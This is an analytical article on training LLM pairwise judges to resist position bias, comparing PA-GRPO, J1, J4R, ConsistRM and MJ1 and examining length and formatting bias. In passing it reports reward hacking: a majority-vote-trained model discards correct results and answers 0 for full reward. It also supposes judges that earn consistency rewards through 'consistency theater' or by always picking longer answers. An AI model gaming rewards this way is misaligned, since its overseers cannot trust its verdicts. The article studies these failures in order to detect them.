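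If the judge is right with probability p in the other order, a right verdict earns more than a wrong one by an average of

2 + 2w(2p − 1)

At w = 1 this is 4p, which is proportional to the judge's accuracy in the other order, as with the joint reward. At its default weight, PA-GRPO therefore pushes the judge in the same average direction as J1's reward, apart from differences in how the two methods scale rewards. At w = 2 the expression is 8p − 2, which is negative when p is below 0.25. If the judge nearly always gets a pair wrong in one order, training would then make it more likely to get the pair wrong in the other order too.

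### Results on four sets of comparisons

The training pairs came from Chatbot Arena, with human votes as labels. The researchers ran untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each pair in both orders and kept only the pairs where its verdict changed with the order. These pairs give the most direct practice in ignoring position. The filter also removes pairs that Llama got wrong in both orders, where a large agreement bonus would reinforce the mistake. Without this filter, the same reward might produce worse results.

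The table compares PA-GRPO with ordinary GRPO for Llama-3.1-8B. PreferenceBench is a set of 2,000 pairs with written criteria for each request. The last column can be calculated from the two before it.

| Benchmark | Training | Mean accuracy | Swap consistency | Consistent accuracy | Consistently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | GRPO | 75.7% | 80.6% | 65.4% | 15.2% |
| MT-Bench | PA-GRPO | 77.6% | 88.0% | 71.7% | 16.3% |
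| JudgeBench | GRPO | 48.2% | 56.1% | 28.2% | 27.9% |
| JudgeBench | PA-GRPO | 57.1% | 58.3% | 32.4% | 25.9% |
| PreferenceBench | GRPO | 82.2% | 85.1% | 76.3% | 8.8% |
| PreferenceBench | PA-GRPO | 86.2% | 87.2% | 79.8% | 7.4% |
| RewardBench | GRPO | 70.9% | 76.9% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| RewardBench | PA-GRPO | 71.0% | 82.7% | 62.3% | 20.4% |

On MT-Bench, the flip rate fell by 7.4 points. Consistent accuracy rose by 6.3 points and the consistently wrong rate by only 1.1, a much better split than J4R's. On RewardBench, the judge became more consistent but gave almost no more correct verdicts. The flip rate fell by 5.8 points, while consistent accuracy rose by only 0.8 and mean accuracy by 0.1. The rest of the drop in flips was matched by a rise in pairs judged wrong in both orders. On some of these pairs, the GRPO judge may have given one wrong verdict and one unreadable one, since its mean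 accuracy is about two points lower than its consistent accuracy and flip rate imply.

The JudgeBench accuracy of 57.1% can't be correct if all three scores cover the same pairs. PA-GRPO's judge was correct in both orders on 32.4% of pairs and inconsistent on 41.7%. An inconsistent pair contains at most one correct verdict, so mean accuracy could be at most 32.4 + 41.7/2 ≈ 53.3%. Unreadable outputs would only lower this limit. Perhaps the researchers calculated accuracy on readable outputs alone, or perhaps the number is a misprint. Other JudgeBench rows have the same problem, including the one for untrained Qwen3-32B, where the reported accuracy is 55.4% and the maximum possible is 48.7%. Consistent accuracy is the safer measure here, and it rose by 4.2 points.

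About two-thirds of the trained model's apparent gain in swap consistency over the untrained model on MT-Bench needed no training. The untrained model scored 25.2% when it answered without reasoning and 68.2% when asked to reason first. The trained model, which also reasoned first, scored 88.0%.

Compared with ordinary GRPO, PA-GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's consistency by 2.2 to 12.3 points on the four benchmarks. For Qwen3-32B, trained in the same way, the gains were only 0.7 to 1.8 points, and consistent accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 45.1% to 43.4%. Ordinary GRPO had already brought the larger model above 90% consistency on the other three benchmarks, which left few flips to remove. J1 has no such comparison for larger models, so these results are the best available hint that such rewards matter less as judges improve.

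### Pooling and the agreement bonus

The paper also tests each component separately and tries three weights. The MT-Bench results for Llama-3.1-8B fit in one table.

| Advantage | Weight w | Mean accuracy | Swap consistency | Consistent accuracy | Consistently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within each order | 0 | 75.7% | 80.6% | 65.4% | 15.2% |
| Within each order | 1 | 75.2% | 83.1% | 66.5% | 16.6% |
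| Pooled | 0 | 76.6% | 84.2% | 67.8% | 16.4% |
| Pooled | 0.5 | 78.0% | 86.4% | 69.8% | 16.6% |
| Pooled | 1 | 77.6% | 88.0% | 71.7% | 16.3% |
| Pooled | 2 | 76.5% | 88.6% | 70.5% | 18.1% |

The agreement bonus alone raised consistency by 2.5 points and pooling alone by 3.6, but together they raised it by 7.4. The standard deviation used to scale the advantages may explain why they work well together. Suppose the judge is right 90% of the time in one order and 30% in the other, with w = 1. If the trainer scales each order separately, a right verdict's average advantage exceeds a wrong one's by 1.2 in the strong order and 2.1 in the weak one. With a single pooled standard deviation, the gaps are 0.8 and 2.3. Pooling therefore preserves the extra weight that the agreement bonus gives the weaker order, much of which is lost under separate scaling.

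The results do not show a steady decline in accuracy as the weight rises. The reported accuracy does fall, from 78.0% to 77.6% to 76.5%, as one would expect if the judge were giving up correct verdicts for agreement, but the first of these numbers is also too high. With a consistent accuracy of 69.8% and a flip rate of 13.6%, mean accuracy can be at most 76.6%. The same calculation for all three weights gives 76.6%, 77.7% and 76.2%.

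The consistently wrong rate is more informative. It stays near 16.5% up to w = 1 and rises to 18.1% at w = 2, while the flip rate falls by only 0.6 points. That matches the arithmetic above, where the update favours wrong verdicts only beyond w = 1. But the rise is small, and MT-Bench has only 80 questions. Each number averages three training runs, which is better than the single runs behind J1 and J4R, but the paper doesn't report how much the runs differed.

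### Pooling alone, here and in J4R

Pooling without an agreement bonus helped on MT-Bench but barely changed the results of J4R's starting model. Part of the difference may come from the benchmark. On JudgeBench, which both teams used, pooling alone lowered Llama's consistency from 56.1% to 55.4% but raised its consistent accuracy by 2.3 points.

Xu and colleagues say the failure occurs because the pooled term gives too little reward to rare successes in the weak order. This is probably not the main reason, because pooling did not do especially badly in PA-GRPO, as it should have if they were right, given that Llama had flipped on every training pair.

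The two experiments also differ in their starting models and training setups. Xu and colleagues started from a model already trained as a judge, while PA-GRPO started from a general chat model with much more room to improve. PA-GRPO also used a learning rate ten times as high, but it trained only a small set of added weights (an adapter), so the two rates are not directly comparable. The noise that pooling adds would do more harm in a setup that learns slowly.

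Group size could matter too. With eight judgments per order, a judge that is right 5% of the time in the weak order gets all eight wrong in 66% of groups, compared with 44% for groups of 16. Pooling still produces an update from such groups, so it can help more when groups are small. None of these explanations has been tested directly, and a single unlucky run in J4R would also explain the difference.

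### Agreement without correct labels

Because the agreement bonus doesn't depend on the label, a trainer might consider using it alone, on pairs that nobody has labelled. If the judge is right with probability p in one order and q in the other, the expected bonus per judgment, with w = 1, is

(2p − 1) × (2q − 1)

The agreement score is 1 for a judge that is always right, but also for one that is always wrong. A judge also scores 1 if it always picks the longer response, the one with more bullet points, or the one that comes first alphabetically. The same is true of any fixed rule based on content, provided it never ties.

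In the earlier model of content (θ) and position (β), the agreement bonus always pushes β towards zero and θ further from zero. Training on agreement alone should therefore reduce position bias but also strengthen the judge's existing preferences, including the mistaken ones.

Evidence from a related method, majority-vote training, supports the second prediction. In this method, a model answers an unlabelled question several times, and each answer earns a reward if it matches the most common one. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that this reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not it is correct. When *From the Inside Out* (2026) compared voted labels with true ones on competition mathematics, agreement rose much faster with voted labels, but without a matching gain in accuracy. The risk of reinforcing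 wrong answers is greatest on hard questions, where the majority is wrong more often, as *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports an extreme case. After 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions, a small Qwen model reached the correct results for two unrelated problems in its reasoning, 68.4 grams for one and a formula for the other, but then discarded them. It gave 0 as the final answer to both and earned the full reward each time. A pairwise judge can't earn an order-agreement reward by always writing the same letter. But it would earn the reward by always picking the longer response, and its outputs would look much more reasonable than repeated zeros.

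Wrong labels do not always harm training. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes it as unsettled when label-free training works, and examines whether the errors in voted labels share a common component across a batch. If the errors point in different directions, they may largely cancel in the update. But a judge's preference for long responses would be a common component, pushing the same way on every pair, so the resulting errors would not cancel.

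### How ConsistRM makes its own labels

*ConsistRM*, from Baidu, trains pairwise judges without labels and reports reduced position bias. Its reward is based on consistency between repeated judgments of the same prompt and between earlier and later stages of training, and does not involve swapping the order of the responses.

The judge writes eight judgments of a pair in one order. Each judgment counts as −1 if it favors the first response or +1 if it favors the second, and the trainer averages these values. It adds the result to the average of the labels that the same pair received earlier in training, and the sign of the sum becomes the new label. If the sum is zero, there is no reward. Otherwise, judgments that match the label earn 1 and the others earn −1. Matching judgments earn a further 0.1 if their written critiques most resemble the others in the group, as measured by a separate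 model that turns text into vectors.

Suppose six of the eight votes favour the second response, averaging +0.5, but both earlier labels favoured the first, averaging −1. The sum is −0.5, so the label stays with the first response and the six majority judgments each lose a point. Even eight votes for the second response would only bring the sum to zero. This makes the first label hard to change, which steadies training if the label is right but preserves the error if it is wrong. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes a similar lock-in under ordinary majority voting as a race between the leading answers.

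The labels were fairly accurate, matching the human labels 80.25% of the time at the start and 91.5% after 320 steps. Removing the mismatched pairs and retraining changed the average score on five benchmarks only from 73.5% to 73.3%, so the wrong labels seem to have done little damage. But the method still used human labels to discard every pair that the judge got right in all eight rollouts. Surprisingly, 80% of the initial labels were correct even without these pairs, which were the easiest for the judge.

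The claim about position bias rests on three versions of Qwen3-4B. The scores are consistent accuracies, although the paper calls them consistency scores.

| Benchmark | No training | Reinforcement learning on human labels | ConsistRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 69.7% | 71.4% | 74.2% |
| JudgeBench | 50.0% | 51.1% | 56.1% |
| Average of the two | 59.9% | 61.3% | 65.2% |
| Gain in the average, in points | – | 1.4 | 5.3 |

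A rise in consistent accuracy can come from fewer flips, better judgment or both. The paper doesn't report flip rates, but we can roughly estimate them from its ordinary RewardBench accuracies, which were 80.0% with human labels and 80.3% with ConsistRM. If these are close to the averages over both orders, the flip rate fell from about 17% to 12%. The share of pairs judged right in both orders rose by about 2.8 points, and the share judged wrong in both rose by about 2.2. Because these increases are similar, most of the gain on RewardBench probably came from steadier verdicts rather than better ones.

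The five-point lead on JudgeBench amounts to 17 pairs, which can be distinguished from chance only if the two judges differed on fewer than about 75 pairs. Without the bonus for similar critiques, ConsistRM scored 52.0% there, so most of the lead came from a term unrelated to order. For Qwen3-8B, the lead over training on human labels was only 1.5 points, and plain majority voting scored 56.8%, compared with 56.9% for ConsistRM.

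It is unclear why this method would reduce position bias. When position decides most of the eight votes on a pair, the label reflects the judge's favourite slot, and the reward strengthens that habit. Training may have mainly strengthened the judge's preferences about content, so that position decided fewer comparisons, but the published results can't confirm this.

### MJ1 and the swapped copy

Kumar and colleagues train MJ1, their judge for responses that contain images, with both labels and an agreement bonus. They copy each judgment, swap the responses, and have the judge rewrite only the evaluation and scores. The original judgment earns up to 0.2 for format, 1 for a right verdict, and 1 if the rewritten copy favors the same response. A wrong verdict that stays the same after the swap therefore earns as much as a right verdict that changes. PA-GRPO at w = 1 ranks the outcomes the same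 way.

Before Kumar and colleagues added the bonus, their judge chose the first response about twice as often as the second, even though the labels were balanced. By the formula for first-slot verdicts, flips towards the first slot must have outnumbered flips towards the second by roughly a third of all pairs. With the bonus, the judge chose each slot about equally often. That removes the overall lean, but the judge may still flip often, and they don't report its flip rate.

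They also don't report a run without the bonus. MJ1 scored 77.0% on Multimodal RewardBench 2, a benchmark of 4,000 comparisons involving images, up from 58.5% for the model it started from. But the training also included supervised fine-tuning on written judgments, a reward for correct verdicts and a new prompt structure, so the bonus may account for much of the gain or almost none of it.

Kumar and colleagues hope that the bonus will also make the judge look at the images more carefully. To test whether agreement is linked to using the images, they gave the untrained model the correct images, images from other examples, or a blank grey square. Its verdicts agreed across the two orders most often with the correct images and least often with images from other examples. So agreement was a sign before training that the judge was using the images, but it may no longer be one once the judge is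 rewarded for it. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a judge could learn "consistency theater", writing coherent observations that ignore the images and still lead to the same choice in both orders. They consider this difficult because the judge has to write its observations before its verdict, but they don't rule it out.

Swapping the order can't detect such behaviour. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) points out that swapping the responses, unlike some other edits, does not change which claims are true. If a response describes a red car as blue, it is wrong in either position, and a judge that never looked at the car can make the same choice both times.

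## Length bias, which swapping the order cannot reveal

A judge that always picks the longer response makes the same choice in both orders, so its swap consistency is 100%. If the longer response is the better one in 65 of 100 training pairs, the judge is wrong in both orders on the other 35, and its accuracy is 65%.

J1's joint reward gives this judge credit for all 65 pairs. Another judge might read the responses but be unsteady, with a 75% chance of being right on each verdict. An accuracy reward gives the unsteady judge 0.75 per verdict and the length rule 0.65. The joint reward gives the unsteady judge only 0.75² = 0.56, so the length rule gets a higher reward even though it is less accurate.

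Combining the verdicts from both orders doesn't help either. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built sets of 30 answers from true and false statements. They added authoritative-sounding but empty clauses to some answers, chosen independently of quality. The judges had to identify the five answers without a false statement. Ranking the answers by their wins found 61% of those five on average. A majority vote over both orders also found 61%, while correcting for length found 85%.

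### What a consistency reward may do to length bias

In the earlier model of content (θ) and position (β), θ includes every property a response keeps when the order is swapped, including its length. A reward that lowers β could therefore raise, lower or not change the judge's preference for long answers.

Suppose a judge with no position bias is right 60% of the time on a set of hard pairs. The longer response is better in exactly half of the pairs, so length is no guide to quality. Now suppose the judge is given a bias of 1, in log-odds, towards the longer response.

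| Judge | Right when the better response is longer | Right when it is shorter | Mean accuracy | Joint reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pull | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 |
| Pull towards length | 80% | 36% | 58% | 0.39 |

The pull toward length lowers accuracy but raises the joint reward. On each pair, the joint reward is the square of the judge's chance of being right, so it is higher for a judge that is almost always right on some pairs and poor on others than for one that is mediocre on all of them. Relying on length can produce this uneven pattern because it makes the judge's verdicts more consistent.

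For a small pull, the threshold follows from the second derivatives of the two rewards with respect to the log-odds, where p is the chance of being right:

accuracy reward: p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)

joint reward: 2p²(1 − p)(2 − 3p)

A positive value means the reward reinforces the pull. The accuracy reward reinforces it only when p is below one half, and the joint reward only when p is below two-thirds. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which lowers the second threshold to about 62%. On pairs between the two thresholds, an accuracy reward weakens length bias and a joint reward strengthens it, even though the lengths are balanced. PA-GRPO's default reward pushes in the same average direction as the joint reward, so the prediction applies to it too.

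This is arithmetic on a simple model, and a real judge may find better ways to become consistent. Training two judges on the same pairs, one with each reward, and comparing their length bias would settle the question. The PA-GRPO paper states in its limitations section that the interaction between order consistency and verbosity bias "has not yet been fully explored". PA-GRPO would be an interesting test case because its training pairs tend to be close comparisons.

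J4R reports gains on ReasoningJudgeBench, where most of the paired answers are close in length, so a growing preference for longer answers is unlikely to explain them. But those pairs also can't show whether the judge developed that preference.

### Measuring the preference

With labelled pairs, the simplest measure of length bias is the judge's accuracy when the better response is longer minus its accuracy when the better response is shorter. The judge that always picks the longer response has a gap of 100 points. A judge that is right on 80% of the first group and 50% of the second has a gap of 30 points, although its overall accuracy on the 65/35 set is 69.5%. The trainer should run every pair in both orders so that position bias affects both groups equally.

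A judge that chooses the longer response more often than the human labels do does not necessarily have a length bias. Xu, Zeng and colleagues compared the two rates on LLMBar, a set of 419 human-labelled pairs, some of them designed so that the worse answer looks attractive. In one group of these designed pairs, the longer answer was the better one in 13% of pairs, but GPT-4o-mini chose the longer answer in 40%. They interpreted this difference as length bias. However, a judge that chose at random would pick the longer answer in 50% of pairs.

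The accuracy gap, by contrast, gives no sign that GPT-4o-mini prefers longer answers. The model agreed with 58% of the labels in that group. If all three figures cover the same verdicts, it was right on about 42% of the pairs where the better answer was longer and 60% of those where it was shorter, a gap of −18 points. The gap is uncertain because the first set of pairs is small.

A correction fitted to the human labels raised agreement on the same group from 58% to 86%, slightly below the roughly 87% that always picking the shorter answer would score.

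Another way to measure the preference is to lengthen a response without adding content, as Zheng and colleagues did in 2023 with their repeated lists. The result depends heavily on the type of padding. When Xu, Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini pairs with equal content, it preferred the elaborated answer every time but penalised answers padded with obvious filler. A trainer who tested only with filler would conclude that the judge is biased against length. Padding tests therefore need additions that resemble what a chatbot would write to score well with the judge.

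### When the longer response deserves to win

A longer answer may be better because it covers a case that the shorter one misses or explains a step that the reader needs. In LLMBar's ordinary pairs, which were not designed to mislead, the longer answer was better 56% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini chose it 55% of the time. A win rate above 50% for longer responses is therefore not evidence of bias by itself.

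Correcting for length can do harm when longer texts tend to be better. In SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human scores, longer summaries tended to score higher. On 20 of its articles, Xu, Zeng and colleagues' correction lowered the share of top summaries found from 52% to 43%. In their simulations, the correction stopped helping once the correlation between quality and length reached a threshold between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the setup.

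A regression of verdicts on the difference in length cannot separate the effect of length from differences in quality. Suppose response A is 100 words longer than B and beats it with log-odds of 1. A may be better by 1 and length may have no effect, or the responses may be equally good and the judge may add 1 for every 100 words. Both explanations predict the same verdicts. Xu, Zeng and colleagues prove that the problem extends to any number of comparisons, as long as each response has its own unknown quality and a single fixed length, because changing the qualities can offset any change in the length effect and leave every prediction the same. In their experiments, 26 times as many comparisons provided no information about the size of the length effect.

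The trainer can separate length bias from a preference for quality by showing the judge the same content at two lengths, since both versions are equally good. Trustworthy labels also make this possible, because the trainer can regress the judge's verdict on both the label and the length difference. But a label records only which response is better, not by how much, so if longer winners tend to win by more, some of their advantage will still look like length bias. And if the voters who supplied the labels liked long answers, the regression will count their preference for length as quality.

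Length-controlled AlpacaEval (Dubois et al., 2024) uses a regression to estimate what a chatbot's win rate on a benchmark would be if its answers were as long as its opponent's. It can estimate a length effect because it scores the quality of each chatbot rather than each answer. In effect, it assumes that a chatbot's longer answers are no better than its shorter ones, which is reasonable for a leaderboard but less so for judging a particular pair of answers.

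### How strong it is in current judges

Recent studies disagree sharply about length bias, sometimes in the same models. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and found that the correlation between length difference and verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges* (a title shared with Shi and colleagues' study), expanded 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length and asked five judges to compare the two versions. An unbiased judge should declare a tie. He scored each judge by the share of pairs where it preferred the longer version minus the share where it preferred the shorter.

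The last column below gives Xu, Zeng and colleagues' estimate of how much the empty elaborations raised an answer's log-odds of winning. Their sets made elaboration independent of quality, so the estimate's assumption holds there.

| Judge | Norman and colleagues: correlation | Soumik: preference for expanded answers | Xu, Zeng and colleagues: effect of elaboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 | – |
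| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 | +0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.010 | – | +0.98 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.003 | – | +0.38 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.007 | – | −0.50 |

The correlations in the first column look too close to zero. Even if the true correlation were zero, an estimate from 2,391 pairs would typically be about 0.02 away from it, yet the estimates for all 21 judges are closer than that. (They judged the same pairs, so their errors may be similar.) These judges also agreed with 79–85% of human votes, excluding ties, so they should show some correlation with length if the human votes do. A scoring mistake could explain the result, though this is only a guess. If a program swaps the responses but not the sign of the length difference, the two orders cancel out for any consistent judge.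 Norman and colleagues limit the finding to the one judging prompt they used.

Soumik's numbers are more plausible but imprecise. With 50 pairs, the 95% margin on a score near zero is up to 0.28, so only the preferences of Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly exceed chance. He also included 25 pairs in which the shorter version was a truncated answer, and all five judges correctly preferred the complete version on 88–100% of these. A reasonable preference for completeness therefore can't excuse Llama's result on the expanded answers, but nobody checked whether human readers would also have called those pairs ties.

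*AudioJudge* (2025) tested judges of spoken answers for length bias on pairs that people had rated as ties, and every judge favoured the longer answer by more than chance would explain. The bias barely changed the ranking of the systems being compared, because it mattered mainly on close pairs and ties made up only about a fifth of the data. It is a greater concern in training, because the model being trained may generate many drafts of nearly equal quality.

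In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) had GPT-5.2 rank answers from five models to 3,000 questions, five times each, and split the rankings into pairs. The longer answer won 53.7% of 149,290 comparisons. The paper calls this a mild preference for verbosity that doesn't explain its main result. The same figure could equally result from no length bias, if the longer answers were slightly better, or from a stronger bias partly offset by the longer answers being worse.

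Among the 15 judges in Xu, Zeng and colleagues' study, elaboration had the largest effect on five cheap models, from +0.98 for GPT-4o-mini to +1.78 for Llama-3.1-8B. At +1.78, a judge with no position bias would choose the elaborated version of two equally good answers 86% of the time. The effect for GPT-5.1 was +0.14, which corresponds to 53%. Several of the strongest models judged only one to three sets of answers, so their estimates are rough. But Whitehouse and colleagues trained their smaller judge from Llama-3.1-8B, which is also one of PA-GRPO's starting models. A consistency reward would have the most length bias to strengthen in small open-weight models of this kind.

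### Balancing lengths in the training pairs

The first step is to count how often the longer response is the better one in each source of training data. In the 65/35 set, the trainer could drop 30 of the 65 pairs in which the longer response is better, leaving 70 pairs on which picking the longer response does no better than chance. Keeping only pairs whose responses are nearly equal in length would remove more of the length signal, but the judge would then get no training in comparing a long response with a short one.

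Padding the worse response provides that practice without discarding anything. Adding 30 pairs of a concise good answer and a padded bad one would also balance the set, with 65 pairs on each side. The trainer can lengthen the better response in some pairs and the worse one in others, so that the judge doesn't simply learn to prefer short answers. If the padding is obvious, the judge may learn only to recognise padding, which GPT-4o-mini could already do.

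Crome, a 2025 method, trains reward models (models that score one response at a time) on edited responses of this kind to teach them to distinguish real improvements from changes of style. ODIN splits the score into a quality part and a length part, and discards the length part when training a chatbot. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes such methods as effective in certain scenarios but generally lacking theoretical guarantees.

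Balancing the lengths of the answers removes the length rule's advantage under an accuracy reward. This may not be enough under a joint reward, because the length rule still earns more than guessing on pairs the judge can't tell apart. The trainer would also need pairs the judge can get right by reading them.

### Length penalties and corrected scores

A length penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each token or character. One common version subtracts 0.001 per character, according to *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), so an extra 1,000 characters lower the reward by one point. The penalty applies equally to useful explanation and padding.

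Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested what else such a penalty changes. They trained a small Llama chatbot with GRPO on scores from a reward model, with penalties of 0, 4 and 8 points per 100 tokens and four runs at each setting. Average length fell from 204 tokens with no penalty to 170 with the largest, as intended. But the chatbot's stated confidence also rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused both changes. The researchers attribute this to optimisation moving from one feature that the reward model scored highly to another. Shorter answers leave less room for hedging, and reward models tend to give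 a confident tone higher scores.

The experiment involved a chatbot and a reward model, so it doesn't show that a pairwise judge would react the same way. But a judge trained against one superficial preference could come to rely on another, and the accuracy gap for length would then shrink without the verdicts getting better.

Other methods estimate the relation between length and score and subtract it. Locally weighted regression, which *CoLD* (2025) lists among the standard remedies, estimates the typical score at each length from responses of similar length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a small auxiliary model to fit the relation, which need not be a straight line. When its corrected reward model labelled pairs for DPO, the preferred and rejected responses differed less in length than with other methods, and the paper reports better benchmark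 results.

Such a correction can reduce length bias across prompts and still leave a bias among answers to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues applied the locally weighted regression to five reward models. Across all prompts together, the average correlation between length and score fell from 0.316 to 0.037 in absolute value. Among answers to the same prompt, however, four of the five models now gave higher scores to shorter answers, and in three of them this correlation was stronger than the one with length before the correction. Training compares a chatbot's answers to the same prompt with each other, so the correlation within prompts is the one the chatbot would learn to exploit. With one of the corrected models, choosing the highest-scoring of several answers to grade-school mathematics problems became 3.6 points less accurate.

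They also surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. In five of them, quality fell in at least one setting, including two where the drop appeared in the team's own re-tests. Another twelve reported better results after training but did not measure enough other features to rule out a shift to a different bias.

For pairwise judges, Xu, Zeng and colleagues propose testing a length correction on a few trusted comparisons and applying it only if agreement with them does not fall. With at least ten comparisons, this check never switched on a harmful correction, but they tested it on 60 sets of answers, so the true failure rate could be as high as 6%. Even with 40 comparisons, though, it switched on the correction in only 59% of the sets where length was misleading.

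### Formatting, tone and familiar wording

An order swap also cannot reveal a bias toward any other feature that moves with the response, such as formatting. Soumik gave his five judges the same content as plain prose and with markdown formatting, such as headings and lists. Averaged over both positions, four of them preferred markdown by margins of 0.40 to 0.76, and GPT-4o preferred it by 0.10. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while the same four judges chose it 73–97% of the time.

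He measured position bias of at most 0.04 in these judges and calls it negligible. But he tested it with two identical responses, where a tie is the obvious verdict. On MT-Bench's real pairs, Norman and colleagues found that the share of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts favoring the first response was 12.5 percentage points away from 50%.

According to earlier work summarised in *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), judges may also favour wording they find predictable, including their own. This preference is harder to test for than one for length or formatting, because a paraphrase that makes a text less predictable may also make it worse to read.

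## Testing whether the bias is gone or only hidden

When a trained judge flips less often, it may have improved at telling which response is better. It may instead have stopped relying on position without learning anything about quality, so it gives the same mediocre verdict in both orders. Or it may be steady only on prompts laid out like the ones in training and flip as much as ever on others, in which case training has hidden the bias without removing it.

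Accuracy on labelled pairs helps show whether the judge has become more accurate or only more consistent when the order is swapped. To test whether that consistency carries over, the trainer needs prompts in layouts the judge never saw in training.

### Where the removed flips went

A pair that stops flipping becomes either right twice or wrong twice. From the identity for mean accuracy,

change in mean accuracy = change in consistent accuracy − ½ × change in swap consistency

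If half of the removed flips become right verdicts in both orders and half become wrong ones, mean accuracy does not change. The table applies this reasoning to three methods. The numbers are changes in percentage points, calculated from the published results assuming that every output contained a readable verdict.

| Comparison | Benchmark | Flipped | Right twice | Wrong twice | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
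| J1, joint reward against accuracy reward | PPE Correctness | −8.1 | +4.8 | +3.3 | +0.8 |
| J4R against its starting model | JudgeBench | −12.3 | +7.7 | +4.6 | +1.6 |
| J4R against its starting model | ReasoningJudgeBench | −11.9 | +7.3 | +4.6 | +1.4 |
| PA-GRPO against GRPO, Qwen3-8B | MT-Bench | −3.9 | +2.7 | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| same | JudgeBench | −7.4 | +10.5 | −3.1 | +6.8 |
| same | PreferenceBench | −12.3 | +7.5 | +4.8 | +1.4 |
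| same | RewardBench | −2.2 | +0.4 | +1.8 | −0.7 |

In most rows, roughly 60–70% of the removed flips became right twice, and mean accuracy hardly moved.

For J1, even the small gain in the table is doubtful, because the judge with the accuracy reward probably gave no readable verdict on some pairs in one order. If those pairs are counted separately, the share judged wrong in both orders rose by about 5.9 points, not 3.3. Whitehouse and colleagues also measured a slight fall in mean accuracy.

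J4R's gain on JudgeBench is 11 more correct verdicts out of 700. At least 43 pairs changed by one verdict, and with that many changes, chance alone could shift the total by about 13.

Qwen3-8B on JudgeBench is the exception. PA-GRPO's judge was right in both orders on many more pairs and wrong in both orders on fewer, which greater consistency alone would not produce. The 10.5-point gain is also too large to be sampling error in the test pairs. Some of it may come from more readable output, though. The GRPO judge's published accuracy is 3.1 points lower than its other scores imply, so perhaps 6% of all pairs were counted as flips but actually contained one wrong verdict and one unreadable one. PA-GRPO also lowered consistent accuracy on JudgeBench for the larger Qwen3-32B.

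### What the judge already preferred

As with J4R, a small rise in mean accuracy may come from a mildly reliable preference that the untrained judge already had but that position bias used to override. The rise therefore doesn't prove that the judge learned anything about quality.

To estimate how accurate the untrained judge would be without position bias, the trainer can have it judge each test pair 16 times in each order and add up the votes for each response across both orders. A habit of picking the first slot gives each response about the same number of extra votes, so the remaining difference mostly reflects content. A tied pair counts as half right. The trainer should combine the trained judge's votes in the same way, since averaging many judgments also removes noise. Training has made the judge better only if its combined votes are clearly more accurate than the untrained judge's.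 Matching accuracy means that it has only become more consistent.

Position bias can hide a model's strong ability to pick the better answer. In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, untrained Llama-3.1-8B, answering without reasoning, changed its verdict on 77.4% of PreferenceBench pairs when the answers were swapped. It was right in both orders on 22.1% of pairs and wrong in both on 0.5%, so when content outweighed position, it was nearly always right. After training, again without reasoning, it was right in both orders on 75.9% and wrong in both on 6.4%. Its mean accuracy rose from 61% to 85%, and much of that gain may come from ability the untrained model already had.

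This comparison is also a modest test of transfer, because the judge reasoned before giving its verdicts in training but could not do so here.

| Benchmark | Untrained, no reasoning | Trained, no reasoning | Untrained, with reasoning | Trained, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 25.2% | 85.5% | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| JudgeBench | 34.8% | 54.5% | 48.5% | 58.3% |
| PreferenceBench | 22.6% | 82.3% | 61.3% | 87.2% |
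| RewardBench | 31.5% | 80.1% | 76.2% | 82.7% |

Removing the reasoning lowered the trained judge's swap consistency by only 2.5 to 5 points, so that consistency does not depend on writing out a comparison first. The paper gives no such result for ordinary GRPO, which had already reached 80.6% consistency on MT-Bench with reasoning, so the agreement bonus may have contributed little to the consistency that remains without reasoning.

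### A gap that changed direction

On JudgeBench, J1's two 8B judges, one trained with the accuracy reward and one with the joint reward, each had an accuracy gap of about 12 points between the two answer orders, but in opposite directions.

What this means depends on how often the better response comes first in the benchmark's original order, which Whitehouse and colleagues do not state. Call that share f. Let L be the judge's lean, meaning always-first flips minus always-second flips as a share of all pairs. If the judge leans equally in pairs of either arrangement, then

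accuracy in the original order − accuracy in the swapped order = (2f − 1) × L

The gap is zero when f is one half, however strongly the judge leans. The original order is random on PPE Correctness, so the two accuracies are nearly equal for every judge and don't show how strongly any of them leans. A gap of 12 points requires f to be well away from one half, and because 2f − 1 lies between −1 and 1, the lean must be at least 12 points.

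Both judges were evaluated on the same test, so f is the same for both and cancels when we compare them. The judge trained with the joint reward favoured the opposite slot from the other judge, about as strongly. The 95% margin on each gap is between 5 and 6 points, so the strength of the bias could still differ moderately between them. The results don't show which slot either judge favoured.

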